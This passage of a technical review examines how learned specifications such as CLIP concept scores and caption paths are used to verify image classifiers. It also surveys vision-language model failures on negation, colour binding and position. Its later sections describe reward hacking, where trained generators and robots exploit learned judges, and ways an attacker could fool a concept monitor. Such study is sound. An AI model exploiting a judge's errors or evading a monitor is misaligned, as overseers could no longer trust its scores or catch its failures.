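The approval step is a good defence against this. A person can check a box on a photograph in a second or two, but can't check a latent radius or a concept vector that way. If the user catches every wrong box, detection errors lead to missing answers rather than misleading proofs. In that case, 45% of queries would end in "unknown" at the best single setting, or 17% if the user could choose among the boxes from all four settings. But checking thousands of photographs is slow, and the experiments did not measure how well users do it.

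A rough box around the beak can still be useful, though it usually includes some feathers and sky. If every pixel in the box may take any value, the query is stronger than the sentence requires, so a proof also covers changes to the beak alone. A counterexample, however, may change only the sky. A box that cuts off the tip of the beak is more dangerous, because a proof then doesn't cover a fully hidden beak. Elboher and colleagues plan to replace boxes with exact outlines.

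The detector finishes before the verifier starts, whereas the stop-sign detector of Xie and colleagues is part of the formula. This keeps the query small but limits the proof to one photograph, so the system has to find the beak again in the next one. It is also unclear how often verifiers can settle these queries, because the paper reports no proof counts or running times for the last step. Its one complete example, about hiding the purple "thorns" in a picture, ends in a counterexample.

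### From two captions to a path

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* certifies CLIP itself. CLIP maps the image to an embedding $z$ and the caption for each label $c$ to an embedding $u_c$, all of length 1, and predicts the label with the largest $z \cdot u_c$. GCERT needs a generator trained on examples of a change, but this method describes the change with two captions, whose embeddings are $u_a$ and $u_{a'}$.

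All the combinations of these two vectors form a plane. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 in it are

$$e_1 = u_a, \qquad e_2 = \frac{u_{a'} - (u_{a'} \cdot u_a)\,u_a}{\|u_{a'} - (u_{a'} \cdot u_a)\,u_a\|}.$$

Now split the image's embedding into a part in the plane, with length $r$ and angle $\varphi_a$, and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to the plane. The path turns the first part towards the second caption and leaves the remainder alone:

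$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp .$$

It starts at the original embedding, where $\varphi = \varphi_a$, and ends at the angle of the second caption or, in another version, of a reference image that shows the change. Every point on it has length 1, because turning the first part does not change $r$.

CLIP prefers label $c$ to label $c'$ when the margin between them is positive. Inserting the path into the margin gives

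$$m(\varphi) = \gamma(\varphi) \cdot (u_c - u_{c'}) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

$$A = r\,e_1 \cdot (u_c - u_{c'}), \qquad B = r\,e_2 \cdot (u_c - u_{c'}), \qquad C = z_\perp \cdot (u_c - u_{c'}).$$

The difference between two labels' scores is a shifted cosine wave unless it is constant, so it crosses zero at most twice in a full turn, at angles that a formula gives exactly. The method finds the crossings for every pair of labels and sorts them, and CLIP's answer cannot change between two neighbouring crossings.

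Suppose that embeddings have three numbers. "Stop sign" is $(1, 0, 0)$, "snowy stop sign" is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, the only other label, "no-entry sign", is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the photograph is $(0.3, 0, 0.95)$. Then $r = 0.3$, the path runs from 0° to 36.9°, and the margin of "stop sign" over "no-entry sign" is

$$0.12\cos\varphi - 0.24\sin\varphi .$$

It reaches zero where $\tan\varphi = 0.5$, at 26.6°, so CLIP predicts "stop sign" on the first 72% of the path and "no-entry sign" on the rest. In the paper's own example, a photograph of gyoza dumplings moves towards "a photo of triangular gyoza". The prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then changes to "samosa".

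### What the path leaves out

The intervals are exact, but they describe a path through embeddings, not a series of photographs. CLIP's image encoder runs only once, on the original photograph. Apart from the factor $r$, the formulas for $A$ and $B$ contain only text embeddings. The calculated effect of snow therefore comes from how the text encoder relates the words "snowy", "stop sign" and "no-entry sign", rather than from how snow changes a photograph.

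Two captions can be similar even when their images are not. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compares separate vision and text models on photographs with captions. In one pair, the captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the images have −0.06. There is some evidence that such mismatches are smaller within CLIP when the captions differ in only one attribute. The certification paper ranked captions of this kind by their similarity to the image's best caption, and separately by their similarity to the image itself. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly for some images of every attribute type, though the agreement varied.

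The path is also very short. The cosine between its two ends is

$$\gamma(\varphi_a)\cdot\gamma(\varphi_{a'}) = 1 - r^2\big(1 - \cos(\varphi_{a'} - \varphi_a)\big),$$

which is 0.98 in the traffic sign example, an angle of about 11°. Real CLIP embeddings are probably similar in this respect, since a photograph and its caption typically have a cosine of about 0.3, which keeps $r$ small. *Make it SING* (2026) illustrates what angles between CLIP image embeddings look like. Small angles correspond to nearly identical images, and its visibly changed examples lie 23 to 36° from the original. A caption path may therefore end long before the embedding of a photograph with heavy snow.

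The path need not contain the embedding of any image. In the paper's search for photographs near the ends of its gyoza paths, the closest had cosine similarities of only 0.91 to 0.92, or angles of 23 to 24°. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, suggest one way to stay closer to real images. They separated the features that text and image embeddings share from those found in only one of them, and showed that adding and subtracting embeddings gives realistic results when only the shared features are used. The certified path uses complete text embeddings, which include the text-only features.

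Nirala, Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* by adding noise to the image instead of moving its embedding. Their certificates cover actual images, but only those whose pixels differ slightly from the original's.

### Comparing the path with image sequences

To test whether the path follows the intended change, the certification paper collects sequences of images that show the change step by step. It fits an arc through their embeddings and calculates the share of the arc on which CLIP's answer stays the same. The discrepancy is the average difference between this share and the share on the certified path. For example, shares of 77% and 70% differ by 7 percentage points.

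The baseline is ExactLine, applied to a cross-fade between the first and last images. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Images | Change | Cross-fade | Two captions | Captions and reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pets | Texture | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Generated food | Colour | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Real cars | Colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Real cars | Background | 21.4% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
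| Real aircraft | Viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Real aircraft | Background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Real food | Shape | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Over the ten comparisons with generated sequences, the cross-fade averaged 12.6%, the two-caption version 7.0% and the reference-image version 4.5%. Over the 24 comparisons with real photographs, the cross-fade averaged 15.1% and the reference-image version 5.1%. The caption path is clearly better than a cross-fade in most cases, but a cross-fade is a weak baseline for changes of shape or viewpoint.

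A third of the real comparisons gave exactly 0% for the reference-image version. According to the paper, this can happen because CLIP's answer never changes along the image sequence. Such a sequence gets a perfect score without showing that the method can find the point where an answer flips.

The real sequences have a more serious weakness, because CLIP helped order them. The paper grouped photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by how close they were to each caption in CLIP's space, and picked representative images by hand from the top groups. If CLIP confuses snow with an overcast sky, both the path and the sequence can share the confusion and still agree. Photographs ordered by something measured without CLIP, such as the camera's angle, would be a better test. The generated sequences avoid this problem because they come from other models, but their images may contain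 artefacts.

### The misalignment budget

The paper tries to account for the mismatch between text and images with a number $\delta$, the misalignment budget. It assumes that the embeddings of any matching image and text satisfy $\|z - u\| \le \delta$, and then asks whether CLIP's answer is the same for every embedding within $\delta$ of a point on the path. Moving an embedding by at most $\delta$ changes the margin by at most $\delta\,\|u_c - u_{c'}\|$. The answer $c$ is therefore stable if, for every other label $c'$,

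$$m(\varphi) > \delta\,\|u_c - u_{c'}\| .$$

In the traffic sign example, the distance between the two labels is 0.89. With $\delta = 0.05$, the answer is stable up to 17.0° instead of 26.6°. When $\delta$ is about 0.13 or more, the condition fails even for the original photograph.

There is also a limit that no image or choice of labels can get around. The margin is the product of a vector of length 1 with $u_c - u_{c'}$, so it cannot exceed $\|u_c - u_{c'}\|$. Once $\delta$ reaches 1, the condition can never hold. For vectors of length 1,

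$$\|z - u\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(z,u),$$

so a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. If even one matching pair has a cosine of 0.5 or less, the assumption requires a $\delta$ of at least 1, and the method can certify nothing.

Measured cosines between images and captions in CLIP are well below 0.5. *UOT-Gap* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.319 for 1,000 photographs with their own captions, and 0.176 even with the wrong captions. In *Modest-Align* (2025), the highest average score among four datasets is 30.48, a cosine of about 0.30 at CLIP's usual scaling. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) reports average angles of 61 to 68° before a change to CLIP's training and about 51° after it.

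| Embeddings | Source | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, wrong captions | Yang and colleagues | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| CLIP, own captions | Yang and colleagues | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| CLIP, own captions | *Modest-Align* | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| CLIP, own captions | *Mitigate the Gap* | 0.37 to 0.48 | 1.02 to 1.12 |
| CLIP with modified training | *Mitigate the Gap* | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, embeddings rotated afterwards | Yang and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.62 |

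These are averages, but $\delta$ has to cover the worst pair, so the required budget is even larger. For ordinary CLIP, it is above 1 in every measurement, so the paper's assumption, taken literally, leaves no part of any path certified. Yang and colleagues measured a slightly different version of CLIP from the one in the certification paper, but the difference is unlikely to matter when the cosines are this far below 0.5.

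The paper did not estimate $\delta$. It tried a range of values and found that the certified share of the path shrinks as $\delta$ grows. Any value at which it certified something must have been below 1, which is too small for ordinary CLIP. The paper also drew random embeddings within $\delta$ of certified points and found that CLIP's answer almost always stayed the same. This checks the inequality, which is already proved, but not the assumption. It is also a weak test, because in 512 dimensions a random step typically moves the margin by only about 4% of the worst possible amount.

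### Would closing the modality gap help?

These low cosines largely reflect the same separation between image and text clusters that can bias Conspec's comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2022) named it the modality gap. CLIP can still classify images because whatever all captions have in common cancels in $u_c - u_{c'}$, so much of the gap has no effect on which label CLIP picks. The misalignment budget includes the whole distance, so it is too pessimistic.

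Missing details in captions don't fully explain the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) trained a CLIP-like model with two image encoders that received identical images, and the training objective still caused their embeddings to form two perfectly separable groups. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow.

Adjusting embeddings after training can bring matching pairs closer. Yang and colleagues rotated one set of embeddings to fit the other, which raised the average cosine from 0.32 to 0.81. The right match then came first in 83% of searches, up from 56%. Part of this gain may be overfitting, because the rotation has about 131,000 adjustable numbers and there were only 1,000 pairs. Matching pairs can remain far apart even when the two sets have nearly the same centre. In *CLIPPO* (2022), matching pairs were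 still more than 0.5 apart on average when the centres were less than 0.1 apart.

A $\delta$ below 1 makes a certificate possible only in principle. In Yang and colleagues' data, the cosine similarity for correct captions is on average 0.143 higher than for wrong ones. If two captions are a distance of 1 apart, a margin of that size allows a $\delta$ of only 0.14, far less than the 0.62 that remains after rotation.

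It is more promising to read $\delta$ as a bound on the distance between the path and the embedding of the changed photograph. The proof of the stability condition needs only this bound, not the assumption about matching images and captions. For a photograph of the same stop sign in snow, the distance could be much smaller than 1. The closest photographs in the gyoza example were about 0.4 from the end of the path, but they were the nearest matches in a dataset, including a samosa, not photographs of the same dumplings after the change. To measure the distance properly, a user would need photographs of the same objects with and without the change, and the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require such data.

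## How reliably do vision-language models recognise concepts?

Conspec and the caption path both treat CLIP's scores as correct, but those scores can be wrong even on ordinary, unaltered photographs. How often they are wrong depends on the caption. CLIP is fairly good at detecting whether an object is in a picture, but much worse at identifying which object is red, which is on the left, or what is missing.

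This section considers two kinds of vision-language model separately. CLIP and its successors, such as SigLIP and SigLIP 2, return a similarity score for an image and a caption. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL pass image features to a language model, which gives written answers to questions about the image.

### Single objects

*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) compared CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector on 300,000 images from the web. An image in which the detector found an object scored higher for that object than an image in which it didn't about 90% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the detector's mistakes.

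That is good enough for a search engine, but a specification needs a true-or-false answer. If the scores for images with and without the object followed two bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would misjudge about 18% of each group. The threshold also has to be set separately for each model. It was 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.147 for an open version trained on other data.

Conspec compares concepts with each other, so it needs no threshold, and some evidence supports this choice. On multiple-choice questions about which objects an image contains or lacks, Pokhrel and colleagues first judged each object against a fixed reference, then against the average score of all objects named in the answers. The change raised accuracy from 70.3% to 73.5% on one set of photographs and from 81.0% to 88.2% on another. However, the result of such a comparison depends on which other concepts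 it includes. The accuracy of their full method, which also uses the competing answers, fell by 9 to 16 percentage points with six or eight answers instead of four, partly because more answers make the test harder.

### Colours, word order and position

Attribute binding means attaching each property to the right object, such as telling "a red car and a black ball" from "a black car and a red ball", which contain the same words. Benchmarks test it with two images and two captions, and count a success only if both matching pairs score higher than both mismatched pairs. Random scores would meet this criterion one time in six.

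*CompoSET* (2026) reports results for several such benchmarks. The table compares a small CLIP model with a large SigLIP 2 model and adds negation results from Pokhrel and colleagues.

| What the benchmark tests | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (Winoground) | 16.7% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| Swapped colours (ColorSwap) | 16.7% | 8.7% | 44.3% |
| Position (What's Up) | 16.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
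| Mixed visual details, including counting (MMVP) | 16.7% | 8.1% | 23.0% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO photographs) | 25.0% | 39.3% | 25.1% |

The newer model is much better at colours but no better at position. Scores far below chance usually mean that the same caption scores higher for both images. If "the mug is right of the plate" always scores slightly higher than "the mug is left of the plate", the model fails every pair. The same kind of constant bias can determine the value of a Conspec predicate whatever the image shows.

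Progress has been inconsistent even on colours. Like *CompoSET*, *Auto-Comp* (2026) finds that SigLIP-style training works better than CLIP's, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the original SigLIP below CLIP on all three of its binding tests. Almost every model tested in *Auto-Comp* also got worse at colour binding when the objects appeared in a fuller scene. Simple colour swaps accounted for only 46.9% of the errors with two objects, so the models often chose a colour combination that was wrong in some other way. Better training may help further, since *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports its largest gains on attribute binding.

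Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training can fully solve the problem, because CLIP represents each image by a single vector. For an image of a car and a ball to fit both "car" and "ball" and nothing else, its embedding should lie halfway between those of a car alone and a ball alone. If red adds the same vector $r$ to any object, and black adds $b$, then

$$(\text{car} + r) + (\text{ball} + b) = (\text{car} + b) + (\text{ball} + r).$$

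Both images get the same embedding, so they score the same against every caption. Kang and colleagues don't test counting, but it would suffer too, because adding the vector for a second identical car and rescaling the sum to length 1 gives back the embedding of one car.

This argument doesn't quite prove impossibility, though they present it as a proof. Their conditions require matching captions to score higher than others, and an embedding slightly away from the halfway point can meet them while also recording which object is red. SigLIP 2's 44% on swapped colours suggests that real models record some of this information. The argument does explain why binding is hard to learn.

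This makes "red octagon" a risky concept in a specification, because a white octagon next to a red car may score just as high. Splitting it into "red > blue" and "octagon > triangle" doesn't help, because both can be true of that picture and Conspec's "and" can't require that they describe the same object. A concept such as "pedestrian to the left of the car" would be close to useless. The object detector that Elboher and colleagues use is better suited to position, since it returns coordinates.

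### Negation

Negation is the best-documented weakness. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples. Many are multiple-choice questions in which the model picks the correct caption for an image from four options. Each caption says that the image includes some object, lacks another, or both. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption named objects that were present, but 3% of the time when it only said that something was absent.

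CLIP does worse than the 25% expected from guessing because it responds to the objects a caption mentions and hardly at all to the word "no". For a photograph of a person, CLIP scores "there is no person in this image" higher than "there is no motorbike in this image", because only the first caption mentions something visible.

One likely cause is that captions rarely mention what is missing from a photograph. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a finding that only 0.7% of the 400 million captions in one dataset contain a negation word. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes the problem to the single vector, and reports that larger CLIP and SigLIP models have the same problem. Alhamoud and colleagues found that models with 632 million parameters did no better than models with 86 million. Retraining CLIP on tens of millions of synthetic captions with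 negation raised its accuracy on COCO photographs from 39% to 54%, which is still poor.

Newer models have not closed the gap on negation. Pokhrel and colleagues measured the large SigLIP 2 at 25.1% on COCO and 24.5% on VOC2007, which is chance level. Mangal and colleagues expect concept scores to improve as vision-language models grow, but there is no sign of this for negation.

Conspec mostly avoids this weakness because it applies "not" to the result of a comparison and never passes the word to CLIP. Pokhrel and colleagues provide good evidence that this works. Their method rewrites "no toaster" as a question about whether a toaster is present, then reverses the answer. It raised SigLIP 2's accuracy to 84.8% on COCO and 94.2% on VOC2007 without retraining the model.

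The weakness returns when a caption contains a negation. Mangal and colleagues suggest that future concepts could contain their own logic, such as "wheels and metallic", but a concept like "truck without wheels" would then probably score high for trucks with wheels. The caption path has the same problem. CLIP gives "a stop sign without snow" and "a stop sign with snow" similar embeddings, so the path between them would be very short, and a proof that the answer stays the same along it would mean little.

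Reversing an answer also has limits. It works for objects, but "a skier not looking at the camera" denies an action, and detecting a skier or a camera doesn't show whether the skier is looking at it. On 440 descriptions that included denied attributes, actions and relations, the method raised CLIP's accuracy from 58% to at most 64%, a gain within the margin of error. Guessing gives 50%. A low score doesn't prove that an object is absent either, since it may be small or partly hidden. If the oracle misses a pedestrian, the property "if the car accelerates, there is no pedestrian ahead" counts as satisfied even when the car is accelerating towards one.

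### Concepts inferred from context

A high score for "wheels" may come from the wheels or from the road under them. The clearest measurement of this effect is in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used Waterbirds, a dataset that places waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP told the two kinds of bird apart in 84.8% of images overall, but in only 38.1% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

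To check that the background was responsible, they split each embedding into 50 directions, removed those that matched descriptions of backgrounds, and rebuilt the embedding from the rest. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 60.7%. Rebuilding from all 50 directions gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from removing the background. On photographs of celebrities, where the worst group had been only 7 points below average, the same procedure made little difference.

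This kind of error is more serious for Conspec than the failures on negation, because it can affect every predicate, including the simplest. Suppose a classifier outputs "truck" whenever it detects a road, and CLIP's score for "wheels" also rises when there is a road. Then the property "truck implies wheels > ears" holds, even though it was meant to expose classifiers like this one. The opposite error is less dangerous, because a truck parked on a lawn may get a low score for "wheels" and produce a spurious counterexample, which a person can recognise if there is a photograph to look at.

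Waterbirds measures how background affects recognition of a class, not of a part such as wheels, so the size of the effect on Conspec's predicates is unknown. Mangal and colleagues' statistical validation on RIVAL10 could not separate recognition of a part from the effect of background.

### A test for real structure

A method that searches for concepts in an embedding space will return something even if the embeddings are random numbers. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a statistical test for whether a set of embeddings has preferred directions at all:

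1. Find the main directions in which the embeddings vary, and scale them so that the variance along each is equal.
2. Measure how far the values along these directions depart from a bell curve.
3. Rotate each image's values at random, independently of the other images. This removes any preferred direction. Measure again, and repeat many times.
4. If the original measurement lies far outside the range of the rotated ones, the embeddings have real structure.

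A second version of the test measures how close to zero most of the values can get when one rotation is applied to all images. Both versions clearly detected structure in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. Neither detected structure in the embeddings of 10,000 images of random noise (p = 0.62 and 0.81) or in random numbers used in place of embeddings (p = 0.55 and 0.60).

Images alone could not separate fog from darkness in the earlier example because both followed bell curves, which look the same after any rotation. But most concepts are absent from most photographs and strong in a few. If we plot two such concepts against each other, the points form streaks that show where each concept's axis is. Zhao and colleagues prove that a rotation can recover such concepts if they are independent and combine linearly.

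Wheels and roads are not independent, however, because they tend to appear together. A direction that combines them would also pass the test, so passing doesn't prove that a direction matches its label. The test also uses directions found in image embeddings, whereas Conspec takes its directions from captions. The test rules out the worst case, that CLIP's space contains only noise, but it doesn't validate any particular predicate.

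### Blur, darkness and obstruction

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They added motion blur, darkness or a black rectangle, each at three strengths. The critical omission rate is the share of images in which a model misses at least one kind of safety-critical object in the scene, such as pedestrians or traffic signs.

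| Model | Unaltered images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94% | 80 to 100% |
| SigLIP | 92% | 78 to 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 72% | 62 to 86% |

Cheng and Li conclude that moderate degradation causes severe failures, but their results don't really support this, because the omission rates were already very high on unaltered images. Covering part of the picture lowered CLIP's omission rate to between 80 and 84%, although hiding part of a street should not make pedestrians easier to find. All the omission rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

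The high rates may also be partly due to how they were measured. CLIP and SigLIP could report only their few highest-scoring objects, and a busy street may contain more kinds of critical object than the list can hold. Qwen2-VL was scored wrong on 98 to 100% of questions about whether it was safe to proceed, but only 2 to 22% of its replies could be read as yes or no, and the rest counted as errors.

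Hu and colleagues reported that CLIP's accuracy drops sharply when brightness changes, which is clearer evidence that degrading an image affects recognition. Properties about fog, snow or night depend on the oracle recognising concepts in such images.

### Models that answer questions

Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA clearly outperforms CLIP models on questions with negation, even though its image encoder is itself a CLIP encoder. The image features therefore contain information that the similarity score does not use. Kang and colleagues reached a similar result by keeping CLIP frozen, comparing every word of the caption with every patch of the image, and training a small network on the grid of comparisons. Accuracy on position rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, where guessing gives 25%.

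Question-answering models still make mistakes. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that they had significant trouble with negation. As models grew, performance fell at first and then rose. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest current ones may do much better. Cheng and Li show one example in which a GPT-family model correctly reported the cyclists and pedestrians in all ten versions of a street scene. It declined to say whether the car could proceed only when a large black rectangle covered the middle of the picture, which seems sensible, but one scene is too few to measure how reliable the model is.

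Conspec's definition would allow such a model to serve as a concept map. The strength of "wheels" could be the model's score for answering "yes" to "Are there wheels in this image?" minus its score for "no". Unlike CLIP's similarities, this number has a natural zero, so a specification could state directly that wheels are present.

LLaVA is far too large for any current verifier. Its image encoder alone has about 307 million parameters, nearly 4,000 times as many as either of the small vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition, and its language model adds billions more. Conspec's shortcut of checking only the classifier's head doesn't help, because a language model's answer depends on the image features through many nonlinear layers.

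A question-answering model can still be useful outside the proof. It could check which of CLIP's predicates hold on real photographs, including photographs of trucks whose wheels are hidden. It could also label photographs to train a small detector like the ones Xie and colleagues verified. A verifier could encode that detector, but the detector would learn the larger model's errors and add some of its own.

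## What happens when a search exploits the errors of a learned specification?

CLIP's accuracy figures are averages over photographs that nobody selected to fool it, so they predict its accuracy on similar photographs but not on inputs found by searching for its mistakes.

Suppose a detector wrongly reports a stop sign in one image out of 1,000, and gives those images its highest scores. An image picked at random triggers this error 0.1% of the time, but a program that generates 5,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score triggers it 99.3% of the time, because it fails only if none of the 5,000 images triggers the error. Cutting the detector's error rate to one in 10,000 lowers the program's success rate to 39%, but generating 50,000 images brings it back to 99.3%.

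A learned specification can face this kind of search from the verifier, from training and from attackers.

### Counterexamples that expose the wrong network

A counterexample to $f(G(z)) = \text{stop}$ may mean that the classifier mislabeled a clear stop sign or that the generator produced a nonsense image. Suppose the classifier mislabels one good image in 10,000, the generator produces nonsense for one code $z$ in 1,000, and the classifier never labels nonsense as a stop sign. Then about 10 out of 11 violating codes produce nonsense images. If developers make the classifier ten times as accurate, the proportion rises to about 100 out of 101. These figures are rough because verifiers don't pick violating codes at random, but counterexamples become less informative as the classifier improves.

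Concept specifications have the same problem. Mangal and colleagues say they would not attempt to verify a concept that CLIP represents poorly. But they judge how well CLIP represents a concept by averages over images, while the solver searches for the worst point in the box, which may be far from every training image.

Wu and colleagues propose that a person examine each counterexample to see which network failed. If it was the generator, developers can collect more training data for that kind of image. They compare this to industrial practice, where verification and product teams keep revising a specification together. They did not measure how much time or money this takes, but most of it is probably spent after the person has examined the image. Retraining the generator changes $G$, so every earlier proof applies only to the old generator. Their experiments used 100 images and a limit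 of 20 minutes per query, so repeating the proofs for one radius could take up to 33 hours. Collecting new training data can also be expensive, since it may require photographing the same street at different times of day.

Cutting the bad codes out of the region takes less work, but then the proof covers less. Neither approach helps with signs that a detector misses. These errors are more dangerous because they produce no counterexample.

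### Training towards a judge's mistakes

When a proof fails, developers may retrain the network and try again. AuditAI trains its classifier from the start to make the proof succeed. Training is also a search over the network's weights, and it can find weights that satisfy the specification for the wrong reason. For example, if a generator redraws a faded "30" sign as an "80", the classifier learns to misread "80" signs.

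Conspec allows another shortcut, because the evidence about concepts comes from the classifier's own encoder. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding $(1, 0.8)$ violates "truck implies wheels > ears", which requires $w_1 > 2w_2$. Training could change the encoder to output $(1, 0.3)$ for the same photograph, which raises the wheels score above the ears score even if no wheels are visible. The proof would not reveal this shift, though refitting the affine map to CLIP after training might if the shift were large.

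The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to earn a high score, or reward, from a judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one learned judge, the gold model, in place of people. They trained a second judge, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against the proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy score means a lower true one.

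Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original's. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and of its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at $e\,d^*$, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Beyond that, the formula predicts a model worse than the original.

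More recent experiments show similar patterns with images, video and robots. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a video generator on scores from VideoAlign, a learned model of human preferences. People then compared its videos with the original generator's in a double-blind vote. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tracks an image generator trained on HPSv2, a version of CLIP tuned to predict which images people like. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used the related judge HPS and, separately, an object detector and a vision-language model. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm learns from a vision-language model's judgment of whether it has completed its task.

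| Experiment | Score from the judge used in training | Other evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, two existing training methods | Rises over 256 iterations | Voters preferred the original generator in 32 to 84% of comparisons and the trained one in 4 to 8%; the rest were ties |
| *Pref-GRPO*, HPSv2 as judge | Keeps rising | Image quality collapses around step 160, with oversaturated colours |
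| Hong and colleagues, HPS as judge | Rises | Scores for showing the right objects fall |
| Gumbsch and colleagues, attaching a nut | Rises | The robot never completes the task |

Only the first row contains human votes. The last is just as clear, because the simulator knows whether the task is complete.

Over-optimisation is not inevitable, though. In a larger comparison, Ye and colleagues compared each model with their own new method. When the generator worked from text alone, the original model lost by 22.9 percentage points and one of the older training methods lost by 10.5, which suggests that people preferred the older method's videos to the original's. When the generator started from an image, the same older method earned the highest reward but lost by 6.4 points, slightly more than the original's 4.2. Hong and colleagues also found that training on HPS raised the realism score on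 a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. Both results would fit a curve that has not yet passed its peak, or has only just passed it.

The judges can miss obvious failures. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb, and the other did not. Eight existing judges picked the better image between 39 and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to open a drawer but left it closed.

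Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors without retraining the judge. On a task of moving a can, the judge had reported success in 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not yet succeeded. They used an automatic search to improve the judge's instructions, which cut this to zero, but the judge then missed 31.2% of true successes. Robots learned much better with the new instructions, and a physical robot did about as well as it did with correct rewards. But the zero rate of false successes was measured on the few demonstrations used to choose the instructions. These show competent behaviour, so they contain few of the strange situations that a learning robot might find and exploit.

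Another common precaution is to penalise the network for moving away from the original. *GARDO* (2025) reports that this prevents exploitation effectively but slows learning, while *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds similar exploitation with and without the penalty once the runs reach similar rewards. These results are compatible because *GARDO* compares runs after the same number of steps, when the penalised run has made less progress on its training task. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the penalty may fail for image and video generators because it relies on the original model's predictions, which are unreliable for images unlike its training data. Their method instead keeps training on a fixed set of real or synthetic examples,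 and voters preferred its videos to the original model's by 32% to 16%.

A specification may create less pressure to exploit its errors than a reward does, because training can stop once the property holds, whereas a reward can always go higher. But developers who train for a wide safety margin lose some of this advantage.

### Attacks on a concept monitor

An attacker can search over images instead of weights, for example to make a concept monitor report "wheels" when there are none. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat over-optimisation against an image judge as the same kind of attack, because in both cases small changes to an image raise a score without adding meaningful content.

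Tests of CLIP often let an attacker change each pixel value by one to four steps out of 255. Such changes are almost invisible, yet they can reverse most of an undefended model's answers, partly because CLIP's margins are narrow. If two captions' embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, rotating the image's embedding by about 8° is enough to erase the average lead that Yang and colleagues measured for the right caption. The rotations in the visibly changed images from *Make it SING* are much larger.

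Hu and colleagues tested their monitor with attacks that targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the monitor could try to give an image the same embedding as a real photograph of a truck. The classifier's head and the concept scores would then agree on "truck", and the monitor would probably raise no alarm. A monitor that runs CLIP on the camera image is harder to fool, because the same small change has to work on two encoders.

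The main defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder on the worst small change it can find for each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the encoder's weights and $\ell$ is its error on the altered image. TeCoA introduced this for CLIP in 2023. FARE, a later method, is also designed to preserve CLIP's original embeddings. That matters for Conspec because its concept directions are useful only if image embeddings stay aligned with the text encoder's embeddings.

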